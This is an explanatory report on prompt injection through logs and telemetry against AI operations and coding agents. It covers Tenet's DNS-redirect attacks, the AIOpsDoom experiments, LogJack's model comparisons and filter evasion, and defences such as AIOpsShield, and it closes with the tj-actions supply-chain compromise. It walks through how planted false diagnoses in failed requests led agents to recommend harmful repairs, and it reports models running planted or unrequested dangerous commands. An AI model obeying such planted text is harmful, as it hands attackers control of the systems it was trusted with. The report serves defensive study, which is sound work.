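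A company is open to the Cloudflare attack only if it has an agent that reads its blocked requests, that agent can change the company's DNS records or pass its conclusions to another that can, and nobody checks the changes. Even if every Cloudflare customer in the Fortune 500 met these conditions, they would make up 42% of the list, not half. Including Datadog's customers would give between 48% and 90%, depending on how many companies use both. The headline figure is therefore, at best, a rounded share of Fortune 500 companies that are customers.

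Tenet has direct evidence for far fewer organisations. It found at least 48 with a Cloudflare MCP set-up that might be susceptible, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. (This 48 is unrelated to the 48% who use Datadog.) Those six make up 1.2% of the Fortune 500, or just under 3% of the Cloudflare customers on the list.

The true number could be higher or lower than six. It could be higher because Tenet could count only the set-ups it detected, and companies have good reason not to advertise how they connect their agents. It could be lower because Tenet counted set-ups that might be susceptible rather than successful attacks, and some of the 48 may require approval for DNS changes or give their agents read-only permission. The public evidence is consistent with anything from a handful of exposed Fortune 500 companies to a large share of the 210 that are Cloudflare customers,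 but it doesn't support a figure of 250.

Attacks could do serious harm even if only a few companies are exposed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies known to run the set-up include a technology company worth over a trillion dollars, a global payments provider and a leading AI laboratory. If an attacker redirected the payments provider's domain, the damage could reach many businesses that have never connected an agent to their systems.

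Callahan writes that about 27% of the Fortune 1000 were exposed through Cloudflare's MCP connection alone, a third estimate that is inconsistent with the other two. That would be about 270 large companies, more than five times the 48 organisations of any size that Tenet reportedly found. Callahan doesn't explain where the figure comes from, so it is weak evidence.

### What the services can change

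Tenet reported the attacks to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. At the time of the talk, it said that "everything was reported, and where fixable, fixed", and that the services accept they cannot fix the underlying weakness on their end. SC Media reports both remarks but includes no reply from Datadog or Cloudflare, so it is unclear what, if anything, those two companies changed. Callahan gives only Sentry's position from June, when it added a filter against one string and declined to fix the root cause.

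Tenet found a separate flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, that could have let an attacker extract data. Anthropic was able to patch it because the fault was in one product, whereas the logging services are doing what their customers pay for when they record a stranger's text.

Datadog could reduce the risk by letting agents read only server logs by default. It can tell these apart from browser logs because a customer's server sends logs with a secret key, while browsers use a client token. Server logs would still quote some of what visitors send, but a stranger could no longer write an entire log entry that an agent would read by default.

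Cloudflare has no token to check, because anyone may send a request to a public website. It has a better chance of stopping the attack later, when the agent asks to change a DNS record. Companies change these records far less often than they read logs, so Cloudflare could ask the analyst to confirm changes outside the agent's session without interrupting much work. The analyst would then see a proposed new address for the company's website, which is harder to approve carelessly than a package name.

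Cloudflare keeps agents further from decisions in its own Managed Defense service, which it described in October (Cloudflare, 2026). A team of agents analyses security alerts. Conventional software with fixed rules gathers the evidence, the models interpret it, and human analysts receive the models' recommendations. A planted browser name might still lead to a bad recommendation, but that recommendation goes to an analyst. The design doesn't limit what customers can do when they connect Cursor to their accounts.

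Tenet offers agent-jackstop, a free set of protective settings for Claude Code and Cursor. The settings block network access by default, require approval for commands and keep programs the agent starts from reading stored credentials. They also include an instruction to distrust what tools return. This is the least promising part, since similar warnings failed in the June tests. Callahan points out that the settings cover only those two agents and limit the damage from planted instructions but don't prevent them.

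### What customers can change

IANS recommends that any agent that reads logs or alerts be unable to change anything, and in particular that it have no access to DNS, login systems or software release pipelines. At the tea shop, one agent would review blocked requests and report on them, and an engineer would make any changes. This would probably be only slightly less convenient, since the shop's DNS records may go years without a change.

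A larger company would have more to separate. Tenet expects the same weakness where a team connects Splunk, a product for searching logs, to a build system, or Datadog to Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Brown lists fraud alerts, support tickets and the mailboxes where staff forward suspicious emails among the channels that outsiders can write to. These mailboxes collect messages from attackers, so an agent that sorts one will read hostile text every day.

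Brown also warns that if the agent used an engineer's login, the company's records will show after an attack that the engineer changed the DNS. The company may then be unable to tell whether a person or an agent made the change, which is especially awkward for banks and other regulated firms, which have to account for such changes. IANS therefore advises giving each agent its own identity, with as few permissions as possible, and logging its actions separately from those of staff.

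Restoring the DNS records may not end the attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker can also leave instructions in an agent's configuration, memory or tools to regain access later. A company that discovers a planted log entry should therefore check whatever the agent has saved since reading it.

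## Misleading telemetry against IT operations agents: the AIOpsDoom experiments

Like Cloudflare's firewall, ordinary web applications log text from strangers who hold no token. A year before Tenet's talk, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent that controls live servers responds to such logs, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. In 162 of 180 trials, the agent chose the harmful repair that the researchers had planted.

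Researchers at RSAC Labs and George Mason University released the study in August 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. But they published a result for every combination of application, agent and model, which Tenet has not done for its attacks, and they built and tested a defence.

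### How an operations agent works

AIOps (AI for IT operations) means using AI to keep computer systems running. It used to mean software that spotted unusual patterns in telemetry. Newer products use agents that also look for the cause of a failure and repair it.

An alert usually starts the agent, for example when too many page requests fail within a minute. The agent then requests logs, metrics and traces from the monitoring pipeline, often over several rounds, and can run commands on the servers to check details such as firewall rules. Finally, it submits a diagnosis and a fix. In some companies an engineer decides whether to apply the fix, and in others an agent applies it immediately. According to a press report quoted in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, some products already make repairs automatically.

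If the tea shop's checkout failed at three in the morning, such an agent could fix it before either engineer woke up, but it would need extensive permissions to do so. In CyberWire's podcast episode *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini says these agents have administrator-level rights and can install software or change how a network routes traffic. The coding agents in Tenet's June experiment had a developer's rights on a laptop, whereas an operations agent may control the machines that serve customers.

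### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The attacker in the study starts with access only to the public website. They don't know which model or agent the company uses, or which parts of a visitor's request end up in its logs. The researchers' tool, AIOpsDoom, automates the attack.

The attack begins with a crawler that records the requests the site accepts, such as logging in, searching or adding an item to a basket. Scanning the site's public services can also reveal what software it runs. The attacker uses this information to choose a repair that would weaken the system, and writes a short text recommending it.

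The tool then sends requests designed to fail, because well-designed applications record errors in detail, including the input that caused them. It puts the text in every field it can safely change. This takes little effort, and it means the attacker doesn't need to know which fields the application logs. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 pieces of telemetry containing the planted text.

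These failures may also trigger the alert that starts the agent, so this intruder benefits from setting off alarms, which most intruders try to avoid.

The study illustrates the sequence with MySQL, a widely used database program. An outside attacker asks an online shop for a product that doesn't exist and fills the request's referrer field, which normally holds the address of the previous page, with a recommendation to downgrade to MySQL 5.5. The shop logs the unknown product together with the recommendation. The attacker then requests a missing page 100 times, which triggers an alert about 404 ("page not found") errors. The agent investigates, reads the log and proposes the downgrade as a fix for a compatibility problem. MySQL 5.5 has a publicly documented security flaw that the attacker can use to break in once the company installs it.

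Unlike in Tenet's attacks, the agent doesn't have to download anything the attacker wrote. It can get the old version from a legitimate source, so banning unfamiliar packages or limiting which outside addresses it can reach wouldn't necessarily stop the attack.

### A false explanation instead of an order

Pasquini and colleagues call their technique adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended job. Pasquini's example on the podcast is a robot vacuum that earns points for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. Operations agents also take such shortcuts. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of how well agents repair failures, counts it as an exploit when an agent deliberately restores a service temporarily instead of making a lasting repair.

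In adversarial reward hacking, an attacker plants a shortcut in the telemetry. The planted text offers a false explanation of the errors the agent is investigating and a repair that would make sense if the explanation were true. An agent that accepts it can finish the job without working through the rest of the telemetry. The term is a little loose, since the agent may simply have believed false evidence rather than cheated on a score. But it captures the main difference from earlier prompt injection, which is that the agent keeps working on the task its owner set.

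To see how much the explanation mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten standard prompt injections, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. They kept the harmful repair and used the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. With the false explanations, the attack had succeeded in all 15 trials of this combination. With the open orders, the agent never once chose the harmful repair. In just over half of those runs the agent recognised an attack, and sometimes it suggested countermeasures. (The published percentages fit 28 runs, although ten orders tried three times each should give 30.)

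The open orders were a weak test of whether such orders can work. The researchers had collected them from public websites, and several were tricks for chatbots that would look absurd in a server log, including a request to write dialogue for a villain and a complaint about a late delivery. The experiment shows that a plausible diagnosis works much better than a crude order, but not that every order would fail. The planted diagnoses also contained instructions, since each ended by telling the reader what to install or change.

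The technique also differs from log forging, an older attack on the people and programs that read logs. A log forger typically adds line breaks or control characters to an input so that the log seems to contain entries the application never wrote, often to hide an intrusion or mislead investigators. Applications can prevent this by removing or encoding those characters. That does little against AIOpsDoom, because the application is accurately recording a real request for a page with an odd name.

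### What the agents did in 180 trials

The researchers ran their tests on AIOpsLab, a set of realistic applications and agents that Microsoft developed to measure how well AI handles operations work. They used three applications: a social network, a shop selling astronomy equipment and a hotel booking site. The agents managing them were ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash, which also supervises its own workflow and can learn from past failures. Each agent ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

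The attacker had one of three goals: to make the agent add a malicious source of software packages, downgrade a program to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. Together with the experiment's other variables, these goals made 36 combinations, and the researchers tried each one five times on fresh machines.

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
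| Astronomy shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| All | 86 of 90 | 76 of 90 |

The overall success rate is exactly 90%. *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a post by Koetzle and Pasquini on RSAC's site, instead gives an average of 89.2% across all agents and models. That figure probably comes from an earlier stage of the work, because it matches the result without the astronomy shop (107 successes in 120 trials). The post also gives 82% for the Flash agent with GPT-4.1, which matches the result for all three applications; without the astronomy shop, it would be 77%. The post therefore seems to mix two versions of the experiment, though this hardly changes the conclusion.

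The attack failed ten more times against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, and seven of those extra failures were on the hotel site. An attacker there could plant text only in the traces, which recorded just the addresses of requests. Web addresses can't contain spaces or most punctuation, so the text arrived with codes in place of those characters. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at ignoring this garbled message. The researchers conclude that smarter models are safer, but on the other two applications, where the message was easier to read, the attack still succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 55 of 60 trials.

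The attack succeeded more often on the astronomy shop than on the hotel site, even though every 100 requests produced only about 5.5 pieces of tainted telemetry on the shop, compared with roughly 22 on the hotel site. One readable entry can be enough for the attack to succeed if the agent comes across it.

The attack didn't require an alert either. When the researchers had the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 look for problems on a schedule instead, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials. With an alert for failed logins, it worked in all ten.

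The 90% is the share of trials in which the agent's answer matched the attacker's chosen repair, as judged by another model, o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. A matching answer is only a recommendation, though. If an engineer has to approve the repair, the attack fails unless they do, and the study didn't test whether engineers would approve it.

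The test applications also had no real fault, only the attacker's flood of failed requests, and the planted text supplied an explanation for it. In a genuine outage, that text would have to compete with evidence of the true cause. The attacks also varied less than one might expect from 180 trials. The researchers wrote only nine basic texts, one for each combination of application and goal, and changed only the labels attached to them.

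Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that commercial products usually clean telemetry before using it, which might remove the planted text. This is possible, since the researchers tested no commercial operations product. But the hotel site gives some reason to doubt it, because its traces accidentally garbled the text and the attack still worked 82% of the time.

### Why the injection filters missed it

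The researchers tested whether three filters could catch the planted text: Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shields, Meta's freely available Prompt Guard 2, and the academic DataSentinel. They passed every line of telemetry and system output through each filter. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel flagged 15%. None of the filters raised a false alarm.

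These filters mostly check for text meant to give a model a new task, but AIOpsDoom's text stays on the subject of the incident, and much of it reads like an engineer's notes. The researchers also suspect that the filters were trained on too few logs, which look very different from ordinary prose.

Checking each line separately may have made detection harder. A recommendation to downgrade a database isn't suspicious by itself, but it is very suspicious as a username. To catch this, a filter must distinguish the part of the line a visitor wrote from the rest, and the wording alone may not be enough to do that.

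### Evidence from newer work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of AIOpsDoom on 2026 models. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still cites the original attack and defence when describing the risks to agents that run infrastructure. However, other studies have tested related attacks. *LogJack* (2026), for example, covers commands planted in cloud logs.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang planted text in security logs and asked a model to identify the malicious entries. Explicit orders to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious entry labelled harmless. A fake note from a security administrator did so 68% of the time when the model had no added protection. This fits the earlier result that a believable context works better than a bare order. The experiment doesn't show how newer models would respond, because it used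 GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of a model that Pasquini's group had used.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacked widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, by planting false information rather than instructions. In one attack, a stranger's comment on GitHub appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and the agent ran the commands in it. Against the best available defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while planted information succeeded up to 50% of the time. Defences that teach a model to distrust instructions may therefore leave it vulnerable to false information.

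The study also describes a new form of log forging. A conventional program reads structured data by strict rules, so encoding a quotation mark prevents an attacker from using it to end one field and begin another. Choi and colleagues found that language models often treat the encoded mark as a real boundary. An application that follows the standard advice on log forging can therefore still produce records that a model misreads.

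None of this shows how often AIOpsDoom would work today. A newer model might well reject its clumsier texts, some of which implausibly blamed missing pages on an incompatible encryption version, but an attacker could also use a newer model to write better ones.

### Removing what visitors wrote

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes all text written by visitors before the agent reads the telemetry. It doesn't check whether the text is malicious.

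To find which telemetry fields outsiders can write to, the company runs the attack tool on its own application before deploying the agent. The tool sends a harmless marker, a string that would not occur by chance, instead of a false diagnosis. AIOpsShield then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where it appears. These fields might include the username in a failed login, the referrer or browser name in a web request, or the address of a missing page.

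For each kind of entry that contains the marker, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, and labels each part. Conventional software checks that the pattern works on several examples. The hotel site needed 12 patterns, and the other two test applications needed 84 and 132.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares the telemetry with these patterns and replaces each visitor's text with a label and a number, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 100 failed logins, but it can't read what the user typed. Engineers keep the full original logs.

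None of the attacks succeeded when they were repeated with AIOpsShield in place. This test favoured the defence, because AIOpsShield found the fields to protect using the same crawler and failed requests that the attack used to fill them. It was therefore likely to have a pattern already for any field that AIOpsDoom could reach. A person who found a route that the tool had missed would be a harder test, but the company would have an advantage over that person because it can read its own source code and add fields to the list by hand.

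### What the defence costs and where it fails

AIOpsShield hides text from an agent, which could make the agent worse at its job. To check, the researchers ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 tasks involving real faults, with no attacker. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

A difference of one run could easily be chance, but 36 runs are also too few to rule out a moderate loss. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm. More importantly, the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed.

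Many real bugs depend on the text that AIOpsShield hides. Suppose a tea shop's checkout fails whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. In the original log, the pattern would be obvious after three or four customers. With AIOpsShield, the agent would see only that checkout failed for "Name#3", "Name#8" and "Name#15", and couldn't tell what the names had in common. An engineer could still find the answer in the full log, but the shop bought the agent to save its engineers that work. A less strict version might give the agent a few facts about the hidden text, such as its length and any unusual characters, though the researchers didn't test this.

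The defence works well when the company's server writes the record and only quotes the visitor, but less well when an outsider writes most of it. In Tenet's first attack on Sentry, the attacker wrote nearly the entire error report, including the error message. Removing everything an outsider could have written would leave the agent with almost nothing to investigate.

Security teams have a similar problem, because the hostile text is often evidence they need. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating intrusions that keeps this text. It separates facts recorded by the cloud provider from fields supplied by a client. It shortens and encodes the client's fields, marks where they begin and end, and tells the model to treat them as data. This preserves more information than AIOpsShield but relies on the model following boundaries and warnings. Choi and colleagues found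 that models misread boundaries, and Tenet's agents ignored warnings.

AIOpsShield can also miss text in entries that are too irregular to match its patterns. It covers only telemetry, so if customers can open support tickets that start the agent, an attacker can put a false diagnosis in a ticket. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no protection if an attacker controls something the agent trusts, such as one of its tools. A malicious tool could return a false diagnosis directly, and AIOpsShield would have no pattern for it.

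For these reasons, Pasquini also recommended on the podcast that companies restrict what the agent can do and have a person confirm any high-stakes action. The experiments suggest this person will need help judging the agent's report. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the planted explanation. An engineer reading the report would have found a correct technical detail that the attacker had never supplied, and might reasonably have taken it as a sign that the agent had investigated the problem properly.

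Conventional software could check some of these repairs more reliably. All three of the attacker's goals break rules that a company can write down in advance: install packages only from approved sources, never install a version with a known serious flaw, and never turn off encryption. The downgrade succeeded most often, in 56 of 60 trials, but it is also among the easiest to catch because public databases list the vulnerable versions of common programs. A check against those databases would block MySQL 5.5 however convincing the diagnosis was.

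## How often models obey commands found in logs

Pasquini and colleagues attacked two OpenAI models. In April 2026 Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, published *LogJack*, a related test of eight models from seven companies. Given the same planted log entries, one model issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials and another never did.

### Eight models and 42 log entries

Shah wrote 42 entries, each surrounded by realistic text, and stored them in Amazon's cloud. They include 17 application logs, eight error reports, eight outputs from CI/CD pipelines, six logs from small programs that the cloud runs on demand, and three records of account activity. Ten contain no attack. The other 32 contain harmful recommendations, such as giving a program more permissions or copying data elsewhere, and following six of those would run an attacker's code.

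Some of the attacks are blunt orders labelled as a system override. Others look like company paperwork, such as a permission error followed by a fix that cites a numbered procedure. A third group splits the command across several lines or hides it in structured data.

Each model acted as a cloud debugging assistant, with three tools for reading and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted every command, so none ran, and ended the trial at the first one that matched a list of dangerous patterns. Shah tried each entry five times per model under each of three sets of standing instructions. The "active" set told the assistant that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" set added that it should report its findings without carrying out any fixes, while the "encouraged" set told it to directly carry out any fix it identified.

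The table below counts the planted command only if it was the first dangerous command and matched the attacker's text word for word. The last column covers the ten entries without an attack. Every column except "only to report" comes from the active instructions.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Planted command, told only to report | Dangerous command, no attack present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
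| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The wording of a log entry strongly affected whether models obeyed it. GPT-4o did not follow one blunt override in any of five trials, but it obeyed an entry citing a made-up procedure in all five. Devstral's stated reason for one harmful change to permissions was that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

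Six of the models also issued commands that would have run an attacker's code. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials, while neither Claude model did under any of the three sets of instructions. Encouragement raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28 but lowered Llama's to 19, which Shah doesn't explain.

### What a score of 0% leaves out

Sonnet 4.6 recognised an attack in 115 of its 160 trials and never issued a planted command, but in 31 trials (19.4%) it issued a different command on the dangerous list. Shah attributes these commands to the model's attempts to investigate or repair the problem described in the log entry. For instance, a model might refuse the suggested change to a program's permissions and then change them in its own way. The attacker would have caused an unnecessary change, though perhaps not one useful to the attack.

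Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in the 50 trials without an attack, so the planted text probably accounts for much of its 19.4% rate with one. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often without an attack (18%) than with one (15.6%), so some of the 15.6% may reflect a general tendency to intervene. Neither comparison is exact, because the harmless entries may have described problems that called for different repairs. Shah also didn't validate the list of dangerous patterns, which includes access to credentials and might count some reasonable investigation as dangerous.

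A word-for-word comparison also misses cases where a model obeys only part of a command. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised an entry as suspicious and removed the outside address that would have received stolen data, but issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system. An engineer who read that the agent had removed something malicious might well approve the rest.

Llama's 44% shows a problem that doesn't require an attacker. Some of the harmless entries were reports of resolved incidents that listed repairs already made. Shah included them to see whether a model would make the repairs again. An agent that does so could repeat last month's emergency change on a healthy system. Llama's 86.2% therefore partly reflects a tendency to carry out whatever a log describes, which better attack detection would not fix.

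### Telling an agent only to report

Under the passive instructions, every model except Llama issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials. This seems to conflict with Tenet's June experiment, in which agents ran the package despite detailed warnings to ignore untrusted data. Forkast quotes Tenet as concluding that a better prompt cannot fix the problem.

Tenet's agents still had to fix the bug, so they had to decide which advice to distrust, and a convincing false diagnosis is designed to make them choose wrongly. Shah's passive instructions ruled out all fixes, genuine or false, so a model could comply without working out who had written the entry.

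A team that wants its agent only to report would do better to remove the tools for running commands, in line with IANS's advice. Llama disobeyed the instruction in 30% of trials, but it could not have run a command without such a tool.

Tenet may also be too pessimistic about warnings. The accounts of its experiment don't include a success rate without warnings, so the warnings may have stopped some attacks even though many still worked.

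### Warnings and other defences for security logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang measured the effect of a warning. They asked GPT-4o mini to do three jobs that security teams give to AI: label a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarise it, and recommend a response. The model couldn't run commands, so an attack counted as successful if it produced a misleading answer. Each test used 200 artificial entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and carried planted text.

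Besides direct orders and false claims of authority, the researchers tried two more kinds of planted text. One imitated the log's structure, appearing to close the entry and add an official verdict of "benign". The other resembled encoded data and never worked. Direct orders succeeded in at most 15% of cases, whatever the task or defence.

Each text was tested without protection and with three defences. The simplest put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data, not instructions. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the third combined the tags and warning with a fixed set of permitted answers. The table gives success rates for the two kinds of text that worked best.

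| Planted text and task | No protection | Tags and warning | Warning and phrase filter | Warning and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
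| Imitated structure, response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Adding the warning and the tags together helped greatly when the model had to label an entry that falsely claimed authority, but made little or no difference in three of the six rows. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from each. The margin of error is roughly seven to nine percentage points for the main results, so small differences between columns could be due to chance.

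Averaged over all tasks and texts, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with fixed answers. This average understates the danger because it includes texts that almost never worked, and an attacker would choose a more effective one. Even with fixed answers, texts that imitated structure spoiled 38% of summaries.

Failures in summaries were also the hardest to notice. Imitated structure succeeded 96% of the time, but the model almost never used an explicit "benign" label. Instead, it left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A program that searched for false labels would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

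The researchers tested only this small, older model. Their work also showed that old results can be poor predictors of newer behaviour. Their simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would get 92% of unprotected malicious entries labelled harmless, but the actual figure was zero.

### Filters that miss an attack inside a log

Shah also tested security filters made to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught one of the 32 attacks, a blunt system override, and Google's Model Armor caught none. A freely available filter from ProtectAI caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless entry. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the text that tools return, so it could not detect the attacks. Results were similar in AIOpsDoom, where Prompt Shields missed every planted text.

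Yet *LogJack* reports that the filters caught the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error codes evidently made the planted text look ordinary. A company might therefore catch more attacks by extracting the message from each log entry and scanning only that text. But the ten harmless entries tested are too few to show how many false alarms this would cause.

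Google declined Shah's report because its bug reward programme excludes ways around AI safety filters. Shah had more success checking the commands the agent issued, since dangerous commands often have recognisable patterns, but the study gives no detection rate for these checks.

### Sonnet 4.6 at 0% and at 90%

One model never issued a planted command in Shah's tests, but Tenet's Cloudflare attack succeeded against the same model nine times out of ten when it ran in Claude Code. Both figures can be correct because the tests differed in several ways.

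Shah wrote *LogJack*'s 32 attacks in advance and used them unchanged on every model. Tenet could revise its text until it worked, and used one AI session to refine attacks on another. *LogJack* therefore measures resistance to ready-made attacks rather than to refined ones like Tenet's.

The agents also had different tools. Many of Shah's attacks tried to get an agent to run a command that would look risky on any cloud account. The Cloudflare agent had a tool for changing DNS records and a report of a problem with the site's domain, so the harmful change looked like ordinary work.

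Finally, Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command, but a differently worded command could make the same change to a DNS record. Counting any dangerous command would raise Sonnet's score from 0% to 19.4%, although some of those commands would not help the attacker.

Other models' results also differ widely between tests. GPT-4o issued the planted command in 52.5% of Shah's trials but chose the attacker's repair in 86 of 90 AIOpsDoom trials. In AIOpsDoom, the planted text offered an explanation for the errors the agent was investigating, and an attack counted as successful if the agent only recommended the repair. Opus 4.6 issued the command in 8.8% of Shah's trials. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own tests found that all 200 attempts against that model failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer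 through its graphical interface.

To find out how its own agent would behave, a team needs to test it with the tools and permissions it will have, and with someone trying to improve the attack, rather than rely on the model's results in these tables.

### Newer models against a stronger attacker

The effect of a better attacker is clearest in the system card (a document of test results) that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The security company Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from how models react to its planted text. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

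The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. "Probes" are Anthropic's safeguard, which checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
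| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 appeared safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but it did much worse against the stronger one, which succeeded in nine attempts out of ten. Someone choosing between the two models based on the older results would have picked Opus 5.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in Shah's test, and Anthropic reports that its successor, Sonnet 5, resists prompt injection better. The stronger attacker still succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts on Sonnet 5, which makes Tenet's high success rate against Sonnet 4.6 easier to believe.

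The Fable 5.1 figures partly reflect the older Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a safety filter flags as a possible cyberattack. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. By a rough calculation, attacks succeeded in about nine of every ten requests it received. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the filter may have left Fable 5.1 with the less dangerous requests.

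Anthropic's probes did better than the filters in Shah's test, reducing successful attacks on Opus 5 by about four-fifths, but they helped Sonnet 5 much less. The probes were tested on general coding scenarios, so they might do better or worse on logs. Claude Code's default mode now combines them with a second filter that can block dangerous tool calls. The coding results don't include this second filter.

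Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because Shade trained on the scenarios it later attacked, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But some attackers can practise on a copy of the target's set-up first. Tenet's Cloudflare attack, for example, worked on the set-up that Cloudflare recommends, which anyone can install.

The available comparison with other developers' models uses fixed attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions. In July, Anthropic reported a 20.0% chance that an attacker would succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. By September the benchmark had new scenarios and attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, while the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. Claude models clearly lead on this benchmark,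 but the results with Shade show that a low score against fixed attacks may be a poor predictor of resistance to tailored ones. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a replacement for Fable 5.1.

### The effect of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

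Sonnet 4.6 obeyed none of the planted commands in Shah's 160 active trials, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of obeying them extends up to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, and about a 90% chance in 100. Both figures are pessimistic because they assume the highest rate in the interval.

They may be too optimistic in another respect, because Shah's 160 trials consisted of 32 texts repeated five times each and so weren't fully independent. If the repeats added no information, there would be only 32 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 10.9%. At that rate, the attacker would need only six attempts for an even chance of success.

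The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but measurements suggest that they often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The July results for GPT-5.6 Sol show the same pattern. One attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would imply about 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

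A likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard targets. Suppose one company in ten has an agent that obeys every planted command, and the other nine have agents that never do. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who sends a hundred messages to one randomly chosen company has only a 10% chance of succeeding at all. An attacker who sends one message to each of a hundred randomly chosen companies would almost certainly reach an agent that obeys.

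## Secrets printed in public build logs: the tj-actions compromise, 2025

In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their CI/CD pipelines. The pipelines fetched the altered program automatically, and it printed their tokens in build logs, which anyone could read on public repositories. The attack did not involve a language model.

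The program is an "action", a ready-made component for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. It lists the files that have changed, so a pipeline can, for example, skip slow tests when only the documentation is different.

### From a moved tag to a printed token

To use an action, a team names it in the pipeline's settings along with a version, such as v45. The version is usually a tag, a label that the action's maintainers attach to one commit. They can later move the tag to another commit, and many do so to deliver small fixes. Each time the pipeline runs, the runner fetches whatever code the tag currently points to.

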